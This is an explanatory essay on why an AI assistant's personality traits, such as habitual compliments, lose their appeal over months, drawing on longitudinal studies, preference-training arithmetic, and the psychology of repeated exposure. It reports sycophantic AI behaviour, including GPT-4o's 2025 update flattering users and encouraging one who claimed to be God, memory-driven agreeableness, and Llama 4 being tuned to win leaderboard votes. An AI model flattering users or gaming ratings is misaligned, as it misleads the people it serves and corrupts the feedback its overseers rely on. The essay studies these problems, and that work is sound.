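# How an AI Assistant's Personality Wears Thin Over Months of Use

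## What it means for a trait to wear thin

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose conversational systems that run on large language models. Developers give each assistant character traits, which are stable tendencies in how it behaves towards users, such as warmth, humour, praise or caution. To learn whether people like a trait, developers mostly ask them to rate a single reply or conversation, then use the ratings to help guide training. But users return to the same assistant for months, and they may stop liking a trait that pleased them at first.

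Suppose Ruth runs a bakery and asks an assistant every morning to work out her flour order. The assistant opens by telling her it was smart to check before the rush. On the first morning she smiles, and she would give the assistant a high rating if asked. The assistant behaves the same way every day for the next three months, but by the third week she can recite the compliment before it appears. By the sixth week it annoys her, and she skips to the second line. One morning she sends half a word by mistake, the assistant congratulates her on that too, and she starts to wonder whether the compliment is there to keep her coming back.

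An exposure is one encounter with the trait. Some studies count each reply as an exposure, and others count each session, which Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, define as an uninterrupted period of conversation with a chatbot. They also warn against using the amount of text to measure elapsed time. Ten compliments in an afternoon may not affect a person the same way as ten compliments over ten weeks, so a careful study records both the number of exposures and their dates.

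From here on, "wear" means that a person comes to like an unchanged trait less as they encounter it more. Researchers need a longitudinal study to detect wear, because such a study measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months. A single-conversation evaluation cannot detect it, because people or models judge only one reply or conversation and nobody follows the user afterwards.

### Grating, predictable, manipulative-seeming

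Ruth's compliment went wrong in three different ways, and a researcher would have to look for each in a different place.

A trait has become grating when it irritates users. The clearest evidence would be falling ratings for replies that contain the trait while ratings for the same content without it hold steady. Users also complain without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. In the researchers' paraphrase, one user reacts to every reply that opens with praise by screaming inside, "Just answer the damn question directly."

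A predictable trait has worn thin only if the user has also come to like it less. A trait becomes predictable when it no longer informs or amuses. One test is to ask the user to write down the assistant's opening line before it appears. If she gets it right and would not notice its absence, the trait no longer does anything for her, though she may not dislike it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a fourteen-day trial of a companion agent called PAIR. As participants grew familiar with its response patterns, their opening messages got about 3% shorter each day, yet their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Some of them may still have tired of PAIR's manner, since these ratings measured helpfulness rather than charm.

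A trait starts to seem manipulative when the user suspects a motive behind it. A liking score can miss this suspicion because a person can enjoy a compliment and distrust it at the same time, so the researcher has to ask about it. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants imagined using a companion app, read its farewell message, and answered two questions about how manipulative the message felt and two about whether they would leave the app. This measures suspicion after a single message, whereas a longitudinal study would ask the same people the same questions every week or so to see whether their ratings rise.

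One habit can provoke more than one of these reactions. Noshin and colleagues found that some users described the assistant's closing offers ("Would you like me to...") as predictable, while others read them as people-pleasing meant to maximise engagement. All three reactions appear in the posts, but we can't tell from the posts whether repetition caused them, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery and did not follow anyone over time. The user who screams inside may have disliked the praise from the first day.

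### A rating with a slope

A small model makes the definition exact. Suppose a person rates the assistant from 0 to 100 after each exposure. The rating is

*R* = *b* + *a* + *s* × *n* + *e*

Here *b* is the personal baseline, the rating this person would give the same assistant without the trait. The first-meeting effect, *a*, is the number of points the trait adds or subtracts the first time. The number of earlier exposures is *n*, and the slope *s* is the change in points per exposure. A trait wears thin when *s* is negative. Finally, *e* is noise from things like a bad night's sleep or an unusually hard question.

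At a first meeting *n* is zero and the slope drops out of the sum. A single-conversation evaluation that compares replies with and without the trait therefore estimates *a* and nothing else. Ten thousand more raters would not help, since each of them adds another reading at *n* = 0. (In practice many raters already use assistants every day, so for a common habit their true count is well above zero. A one-off rating does not reveal how far along they are.)

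This matters most when a developer has to choose between two traits. In an invented example, Ruth's baseline is 60, compliments start at +15 with a slope of −0.3, and plain brevity starts at +6 with a slope of zero. On the first morning, compliments lead by 75 to 66. After thirty exposures the two are level, and after ninety brevity leads by 66 to 48. A developer who tested both traits once would have picked compliments, which are the better choice only for the first month.

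Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, fitted a fuller model of this kind, with a separate baseline and slope for each participant, to a month of ratings from about 2,000 British adults. Some participants talked to an assistant that joked, showed emotion and behaved like a friend, and others talked to a cold, formal one. On a 100-point scale of how engaging people found the assistant, the friendly one led by 11 points in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while the formal assistant's rose by 0.19, so less than half of the lost lead was wear in the strict sense, and the rest came from the formal assistant's gains. If both trends stayed linear, the ratings would cross at around the thirty-second session, but the trial ended long before that, and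 liking may drop quickly and then level off instead of falling in a straight line.

Slopes can also be positive. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants' ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from session to session, as did their sense of closeness to it, while ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. However, these ratings cover the whole assistant. The model's baseline *b* may have been rising, which can hide a trait that is wearing thin. Only a comparison group whose assistant lacks the trait can separate the two effects.

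Software companies have long had names for rises and falls in engagement with a new feature. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper, describes the novelty effect, in which interest fades as the feature becomes familiar, and the primacy effect, in which engagement grows as people adopt it. One of its examples shows that more clicks don't always mean people like a change. Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened a different mail program, and clicks on the button jumped by 28%, but the gain then shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers attribute this to confusion among users, who clicked again expecting the old behaviour and eventually learned to stop.

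### Four things that look like wear

Suppose a user's ratings do fall over three months. Wear is one explanation among several.

An assistant's personality may seem to wear thin because the company has updated the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) includes a timeline of ChatGPT's changes in 2025. In April, an update to the model GPT-4o brought a backlash against its sycophancy, or undeserved agreement and praise. Later that year OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, withdrew GPT-4o, revived it for paying users after protests, and in October announced a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about it. People who rated "ChatGPT" throughout the year were therefore rating several different personalities. OpenAI's release note *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the previous version's tone as sometimes "cringe" and promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." An update affects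 everyone on the same date, whereas wear depends on how often each person has encountered the trait. Sadeghi and colleagues describe separating the two by bringing in a fresh group partway through a study and comparing newcomers with veterans on the same day. If the newcomers are just as annoyed, the veterans' months of use are probably not the cause.

The assistant's memory of the user may have grown and altered its behaviour, even without an update. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students. They then had five models answer requests for personal advice, with and without what the students had revealed. A memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference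 in GPT 5.1. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where stored facts about a user sway an answer that should have been neutral. A user who complains after two months that such a model flatters too much may be right, because the flattery may have increased as the memory grew. Studies can control for this by giving some participants an assistant without memory. Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both did so, and memory made no detectable difference in either trial to how engaging or useful people found the assistant.

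The user's needs may also have changed. Someone who first came for birthday poems and now comes with tax questions may find the same jokes tiresome because they don't suit the subject. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most evaluations assume the user's goal is fixed, which is true within a session but often not over months. Usage data loosely support this. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, against 44% for the newest users. Comparing ratings only within one kind of task removes much of this problem.

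Those percentages come from different people, though, and the early arrivals may have been more work-minded from the start. Any average taken from a changing group of users has the same problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that among posts asking for help, the share complaining that ChatGPT was not working as expected grew from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. Individual users may have become more demanding, or more demanding users may have joined. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) could separate these two kinds of change because it followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. Individuals hardly changed their habits. The shifts in the population were about three times as large and came mainly from newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. The study measured how people use an assistant, not how much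 they like it, but average liking can likewise fall without any individual liking the assistant less.

### The users who left

Attrition, the loss of participants or users before a study ends, can also distort the average. This happens when those who leave differ from those who stay, and it usually hides wear rather than making it appear where there is none.

Suppose 100 users all start by rating an assistant at 70. Over three months, 40 of them grow irritated by its manner, lower their ratings to 40, and leave. The other 60 come to like it more, raise their ratings to 75, and stay. A company that surveys only its current users would see an average of 75 and conclude that familiarity had raised the personality's rating by five points. But the average across all 100 original users is (40 × 40 + 60 × 75) / 100 = 61, a fall of nine points.

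Following individuals does not fix this if the analysis keeps only those who finish, because each of the 60 did go from 70 to 75. The company needs the last rating from each person who left, and it seldom has one. Anthropic acknowledges that its own data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Sadeghi and colleagues make a related point about experiments that sort people by days of exposure, since those with the most days are probably the most loyal.

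The error equals the share of people who left multiplied by the gap between the stayers' average and the leavers'. In the example, that is 0.4 × 35, or 14 points. If a tenth had left and the gap were the same, the error would be 3.5 points. Controlled trials are closer to the second case. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, 999 completed all five, a loss of just under 10% that did not differ detectably between versions of the chatbot. The researchers paid $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing. Such payments keep people talking to an assistant they would otherwise have dropped, so their irritation stays in the data.

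## How ratings of single conversations favour some traits

Developers usually settle on an assistant's manner before anyone has used it for a month. Training can then turn a behaviour that raters only slightly prefer into something the assistant does every time.

### From a vote to a habit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a release went wrong that year, describes the company's training process in unusual detail. Engineers first train a model on ideal replies written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. Some signals concern accuracy or safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes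 how the finished model behaves.

To turn liking into a number, developers usually start with comparisons. Suppose a model answers Ruth's flour question twice, once with a compliment at the top and once without, and a rater picks the reply she prefers. After collecting many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then stand in for the rater. Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

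*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q*₁ − *q*₂)))

*P* is the probability that reply 1 beats reply 2, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their scores. *P* is 50% when the scores are equal, 64% when reply 1 scores 0.58 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

The formula has no term for how often the rater has seen a style before, so nothing in it corresponds to the exposure count *n* or the slope *s* in the earlier rating model. If Ruth votes for the compliment on her first morning and against it on her sixtieth, the two votes cancel, just as they would if two different people had cast them.

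Public votes give some idea of which tones people prefer. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank models. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of the replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them. The tones weren't assigned at random, so cheerful replies may also have been better in other ways, but a positive tone still helped in a regression that accounted for each model's overall strength.

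Automated judges have similar weaknesses. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language models acting as judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. In its experiments, less than 1% of biased data was enough to produce a significant bias.

The complimentary reply won only 64% of the votes, but training can make compliments far more common than that. In the textbook version, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best solution multiplies the odds of a feature by exp(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the feature's lead in reward and *k* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model compliments people in one reply out of five, which is odds of 0.25. With a lead of 0.58 and an illustrative *k*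 of 0.1, the odds become 0.25 × exp(5.8), or about 83 to 1, so the model compliments people in 99% of its replies. Real training usually stops short of this solution and mixes in other signals, but it pushes in the same direction. Ruth then gets the compliment every morning with no alternative, although the raters saw it only once, next to a plain reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before a release, OpenAI scores the candidate model in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts who know the company's guidelines also spend a lot of time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". After safety tests, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their side-by-side choices and how much they use it.

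An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, got through all of this. It combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

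A rating records how a reply feels to the user when they read it. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations that found rare cases in which the assistant undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. These people at first rated the conversations positively.

The offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update. A week later, it called this the wrong decision.

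The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples and complaints on social media. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o responded with enthusiastic encouragement. The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and said he felt like Mark Twain. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to weigh long-term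 satisfaction heavily.

That is weak evidence of wear, because most of the people complaining that weekend had had the new personality for only two or three days. Some of the replies they posted, such as those encouraging a person who claimed to be God, would have been bad even once and would have alarmed someone who had never used ChatGPT.

Users could have tired of the flattery within days, since someone who sends forty messages a day could have seen it more than a hundred times by Sunday night. But the users in the A/B test presumably saw it repeatedly too, and on average they liked it. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the length of that test or any ratings by day, so outsiders can't check whether liking fell. Scale may be a simpler explanation, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and a fault too rare to move the average in a small test will still produce many screenshots once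 everyone has the model.

Nolan also quotes a guess by Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, that flattering answers probably win side by side but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that beat the old one in taste tests in 1985 but then drew protests from drinkers. This fits the arithmetic above, and a whole day of flattering replies could be enough to produce the effect, without months of use. Piper's explanation is still a guess, but the episode shows that a trait can pass the reward signals, the offline tests and the A/B test and still provoke a backlash within days.

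OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These early trials could show whether a personality wears thin if they ran long enough and OpenAI tracked each volunteer's ratings.

### Llama 4 and the taste of voters

In the same month, a dispute arose over a model that Meta had tuned to please voters. Meta's launch message for Llama 4 Maverick, which the blogger Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. The score was for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different model to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed the public model lacked the tested version's expressive, emoji-filled replies.

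LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the match-ups. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and it announced a change to its rules. Meta had, however, labelled the model experimental. The ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

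Meta had also tested variants privately on the site before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27. LMArena let some companies publish only their best result. This inflates a ranking even when the variants are equally good, because the highest of 27 noisy scores is probably a lucky one. The researchers, several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

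LMArena already had a partial remedy, which it calls style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *g* × *z*)))

Here *z* is the difference between the two replies in some feature of style, and *g* is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, *z* is the difference in word count divided by the combined word count, so 520 words against 500 gives about 0.02, and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Similar terms cover headers, bold text and lists. If a model wins votes through length or layout, those votes now raise *g* instead of the model's score. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

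The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental Llama 4 dropped from second place to fifth under style control. That drop is small compared with the gap between second and 32nd, so length and layout probably explain only part of the model's success. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the model also lost rank when LMArena extended style control to emojis and sentiment.

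Style control removes the average voter's current preference for a style from a model's score, but it can't show whether that preference will last. If voters tired of emojis, *g* would shrink over the months, but it would also shrink if new voters liked emojis less than the earlier ones did.

### Raters who have seen thousands of replies

One could object that if a style wears thin, these judges' votes should already reflect it. Professional raters read thousands of replies, and an A/B test among ChatGPT's users will include people who have used it daily for a year.

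Ratings of single conversations partly reflect fatigue with a habit. When a habit is already common, raters who are tired of it vote against it and lower its score, but the score averages their votes with everyone else's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compliment gives a reply a lead of 0.6 in log-odds, and that the lead shrinks by 0.01 with each exposure. A newcomer picks the reply with the compliment 65% of the time. After a hundred exposures the lead is −0.4, and a rater picks that reply 40% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of newcomers and veterans picks it 52% of the time, so the panel looks nearly indifferent even though the newcomers like compliments and the veterans dislike them.

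Engineers could separate the groups by replacing *g* in the formula with *g* + *h* × *n*, where *n* is again the number of exposures. A negative *h* would be a sign of wear if the votes came from the same raters at different times.

Reading thousands of replies may also not tire a rater in the same way that months of use tire Ruth. The replies usually come from several models in mixed order and answer other people's questions, and the rater reads them as a job. Ruth uses one assistant with one manner, and she wants to get to the ovens. Raters might tire sooner than she does because they read so much, or later because they see more variety.

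The objection is weakest for a new trait. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has no experience of the new personality when she enters an A/B test, so *n* starts at zero for her too. It grows during the test, and a company could compare her first week with her fourth if the test ran that long, but a single average over the whole period would hide any decline.

A leaderboard from the data company Scale AI comes closer to everyday use. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, people compare pairs of replies during their own chats, and the interface encourages them to switch to the winning model. They can vote several times in one conversation, so the same person may judge many replies to questions that matter to them. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time when it turns the votes into a Bradley-Terry ranking. The leaderboard would be much better for detecting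 a personality wearing thin if it also included each voter's history.

### What the laboratories measure now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evaluations of character in 2026. Neither company's evaluations follow the same user for weeks.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 596 short test conversations based on the Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave. The guide covers personality and tone as well as safety. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the highest rate at 89%.

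Grading against a written standard such as the Model Spec gives some protection against flattery that raters enjoy, because the Spec discourages sycophancy whether or not people like it. But the grader reads each test conversation separately, so a model could open all 596 replies with the same acceptable pleasantry and lose no marks for repetition. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps.

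Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 sessions in which a model simulating a user probes the assistant and another model scores its behaviour on several dozen qualities, including warmth, fun, condescension and being a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging or moralising. Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and fun. Anthropic also scores character drift, the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. Drift is almost the reverse of wear, because the assistant changes and the user may not. If an assistant kept the same cheerful manner for six months, it would score perfectly on drift, but Ruth might still switch to a competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of long sessions.

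*Claude’s values across models and languages*, also from Anthropic, placed 309,815 real conversations on four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth, with more humour and encouragement, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards rigour and was more likely to criticise users' work. These results are useful for studying how a personality wears thin because they show how much of a trait people actually get, though not what they think of it. Anthropic says it has not yet studied the effects on users.

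In another analysis, on how people seek personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Filtering keeps heavy users from dominating the results, but it also discards their return visits, where signs of the assistant's personality wearing thin would appear.

Companies avoid following individual users partly for privacy reasons. When Anthropic studied emotional conversations in 2025, its researchers looked only at clusters of conversations from many users. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported the company's caveat that this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. The same limitation makes it difficult to study how an assistant's personality wears thin.

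Interconnects' *Character training* estimates that the leading laboratories probably have ten or more internal evaluations for every public one, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could already have months of unpublished data on how individual users respond to a personality.

OpenAI has shown that a longer study is feasible. It worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* lists the model's personality among the features tested. A companion study observed around 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months, according to heise's *OpenAI study*. But the trial focused on loneliness, contact with other people, and dependence on the chatbot, rather than on whether participants still enjoyed the personality in the fourth week. In MIT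 Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, three employees recall that some of their colleagues doubted the study, because they wanted more participants and a stricter design. One idea that came out of it, a nudge to take a break during very long sessions, made no progress for months.

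## How familiarity changes liking

Psychologists have studied how repetition affects people's liking for nonsense words, advertisements, new acquaintances and spouses. Familiarity often makes people like something more. Whether an assistant's trait wears thin or grows on people may depend on the kind of trait and how often they encounter it.

### Ease and tedium

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed students nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some once or twice and others as many as 25 times. The students gave better ratings to the items they had seen more often, although nothing pleasant had happened while they looked. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* (2011), by Reis, Maniaci and colleagues, describes a classroom version. Four women each visited a class a different number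 of times over a semester (0, 5, 10 or 15) without talking to the students. Afterwards, the students gave higher ratings to the women who had come more often.

Reis and colleagues review several explanations for why familiarity increases liking. One is that people are wary of new things until they prove harmless. Another is that familiar things are easier to take in, and that ease feels mildly pleasant. The effect doesn't always appear. The Psychologist, a magazine, describes an experiment in which people looked at 24 faces different numbers of times, then rated those faces along with 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference to how much they thought they would like the person.

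None of this explains why people get sick of a favourite song. In 1970 Daniel Berlyne proposed that two processes run at once. Growing ease raises liking quickly and then levels off, while tedium builds slowly and keeps building. Liking therefore climbs, flattens into a peak and then sinks, in the shape of an upside-down U. With invented numbers, the change in Ruth's liking for her morning compliment after *n* exposures might be

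12 × (1 − exp(−*n*/5)) − 0.4 × *n*

The first part, ease, adds at most 12 points, and the second, tedium, subtracts 0.4 points with each exposure. Her liking peaks at about the ninth exposure, 6 points above where it began. It returns to its starting level by the thirtieth and is 24 points below that level by the ninetieth. A trial that stopped after five exposures would record a sizable gain. The rising ratings in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial could be the early part of a curve like this one, though they fit a steady climb just as well.

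Tedium also differs from habituation, which is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. If Ruth merely habituates, the compliment stops pleasing her and its effect on her rating shrinks to zero. Only something more, such as tedium, would make her want the compliment to stop.

Experiments support the upside-down U, but they don't place its peak at a single number of exposures. In 2017 Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose and then fell. This pattern appeared for every kind of visual material but not for sounds, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Boredom doesn't easily explain why the pattern was missing at the lengths in between. The researchers concluded that no existing model adequately explains the data, so Berlyne's account is better as a description of the curve than as an explanation of it.

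Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found that the size of the exposure effect depended on how complex the material was, how long people saw it, in what order it came and how many times it appeared. Four experiments based on Zajonc's materials show how much the point at which liking peaks can vary. In two of them, liking kept rising with exposure. When the experimenters made people pay closer attention, liking rose and then fell, and with simpler words it fell from the start. Closer attention and simpler material both speed up familiarity, so liking starts to fall sooner.

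### Wear-out in advertising

Advertisers call the downward half of the curve wear-out. In 2015, Schmidt and Eisend pooled experiments on repeated advertisements and found that attitudes towards the brand peaked at about ten exposures. If the same number applied to an assistant's compliments, Ruth would reach the peak in the second week. Someone who sends forty messages a day and gets a compliment in every reply would reach it on the first day.

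*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of wear-out to assistants that remember their users. The researchers asked models several different questions about one of a user's interests and scored the variety of the answers as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs, so identical answers score 0. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 without a memory system and between 0.54 and 0.63 with one, depending on the system. Memory can therefore expose a user to the same personal reference more often, even when the questions differ. However, the study used no human raters, and users may welcome some of that similarity, as when a vegetarian wants every recipe to leave out meat.

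An advertisement interrupts what people came for, whereas the compliment Ruth gets comes with an answer she asked for. That could make her like the compliment more or less. In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974) repeatedly showed people things they had at first liked or disliked. Liking rose with exposure in both cases, except when the experimenters paired every exposure with something negative. If the flour calculation is good, some of its appeal might keep carrying over to the compliment. But if Ruth is in a hurry and has to read past the compliment each time, every exposure comes with a small annoyance.

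### People who charm strangers

Unlike nonsense words, assistants have personalities. The closest human parallel to a showy assistant may be a person who makes an excellent first impression, and psychologists have followed such people over repeated meetings.

In 1998 Delroy Paulhus published two studies of self-enhancers, people who see themselves in an unrealistically positive light. Strangers met in small discussion groups and rated one another. Group members rated the self-enhancers as agreeable, well adjusted and competent after the first meeting, but negatively after seven weeks. Ratings of people high in narcissism, which combines an inflated self-image with entitlement, changed in the same way.

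Later research supports the claim that self-enhancers lose their appeal more strongly than the claim that people come to dislike them. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined studies of how other people judge self-enhancers. Among raters who had never met the person, self-enhancement correlated at 0.11 with favourable ratings, across 22 studies and 3,633 people. Among raters who already knew the person, the correlation was −0.04, across 30 studies and 7,201 people, and did not differ reliably from zero. Even the early advantage is small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. And because the strangers and the acquaintances mostly come from different studies, the comparison doesn't show whether individual raters changed their minds.

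Dufner and colleagues also found one reason why some studies make self-enhancers look worse. Researchers sometimes measure self-enhancement by subtracting peers' opinion of a person from his opinion of himself. If they then correlate the result with that same peer opinion, someone whom peers dislike will score as a self-enhancer partly because they dislike him. Eight sets of results that used this method gave a correlation of −0.22. Dufner and colleagues left them out of the comparison between strangers and acquaintances.

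Studies that followed the same groups over time found mixed results. *Do Narcissism and Emotional Intelligence Win Us Friends?* measured popularity in 15 peer groups, 273 people in all, when they first met and three months later. According to Seidman and Chopik (2026), in *From Spark to Strain?*, narcissists in these groups were more popular, but they gained less than others did from friends' usual tendency to like each other more over time. Leckelt, Geukes and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Narcissism and Popularity Over Time*, followed students who had just met. Assertive behaviour made students more popular over time, while those high in rivalry, the hostile side of narcissism that involves putting others down, lost popularity. Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* similarly reports that people welcome expressive and dominant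 behaviour but not arrogant and combative behaviour.

In their own study, the largest, Seidman and Chopik analysed up to six years of annual satisfaction ratings from 5,869 German couples. They expected narcissists' partners to start out happier but then lose satisfaction faster. Partners of people high in rivalry were less satisfied to begin with, but their satisfaction did not fall any faster. Among 533 couples who had been together for about six months on average, a partner's rivalry was not reliably linked to initial satisfaction or to how satisfaction changed. This is good evidence against a slow decline over years, but the study could have missed a quick one because it included only people who had the same partner in at least two of the annual surveys. Relationships that lasted only a few months would probably not be in the data.

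### Too much of a good quality

In 1995 the sociologist Diane Felmlee used the term "fatal attraction" for cases in which the quality that first drew someone to a partner later became the one they disliked. Her early work relied on students, who were often looking back on relationships that had ended. Felmlee, Flynn and Bahr (Free Inquiry in Creative Sociology, 2008) surveyed 208 adults, averaging 36 years old, at an athletic club. For each of 26 desirable qualities, people rated how strongly it had attracted them to their partner and whether the partner now had too little, too much or the ideal amount of it.

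In all, 69% said that their partner now had too much of at least one quality that had attracted them. This figure is less striking given that each person had 26 chances to report one. If the answers were independent, a 4.5% chance per quality would produce a total of about 70%. The more informative result is that the stronger the initial attraction to a quality, the more likely people were to find it excessive later. This held for all seven groups of qualities examined, and in both existing and ended relationships.

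About a quarter of the sample had liked their partner's independence at first and now thought their partner was too independent. When people described their partners in their own words, extraversion accounted for 27% of the fatal attractions, more than any other kind of quality. One woman had liked her boyfriend's friendliness and now disliked his flirting with others. Over a fifth of the sample complained about quieter qualities, calling their partner too efficient or too organised.

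Felmlee's *Be careful what you wish for* (1998) examined 301 relationships that had ended and found that attraction to a quality was more likely to turn into dislike when people saw the quality as extreme, unique or unlike their own, and less likely when they saw it as similar to their own. In the 2008 survey, too, the more people saw a quality in themselves, the less they complained that their partner had too much of it, although for extraversion the link was too weak to be statistically reliable.

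Both studies rely on memory. A woman whose husband's ambition now annoys her may overestimate how much it once attracted her, because it is on her mind. Felmlee and colleagues point out that a study following couples from the start could show when the change happens.

### Does knowing more mean liking less?

Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) argued in *Less is more* that familiarity usually lowers liking. When people know little about a stranger, they make flattering assumptions, above all that the stranger is like them. Each new fact may reveal a difference, and an early difference makes people interpret later facts as further differences.

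In one of Norton and colleagues' experiments, participants read 4, 6, 8 or 10 traits, drawn at random from a list of positive and negative ones, and rated how much they would like a person who had them. Participants who read more traits tended to give lower ratings (r = −0.23). The researchers also questioned members of a dating site. Those who had been on a first date knew more about the other person, and liked them less, than those whose date was still to come. Yet when the researchers asked people in general terms, most expected to like someone more if they knew more about them.

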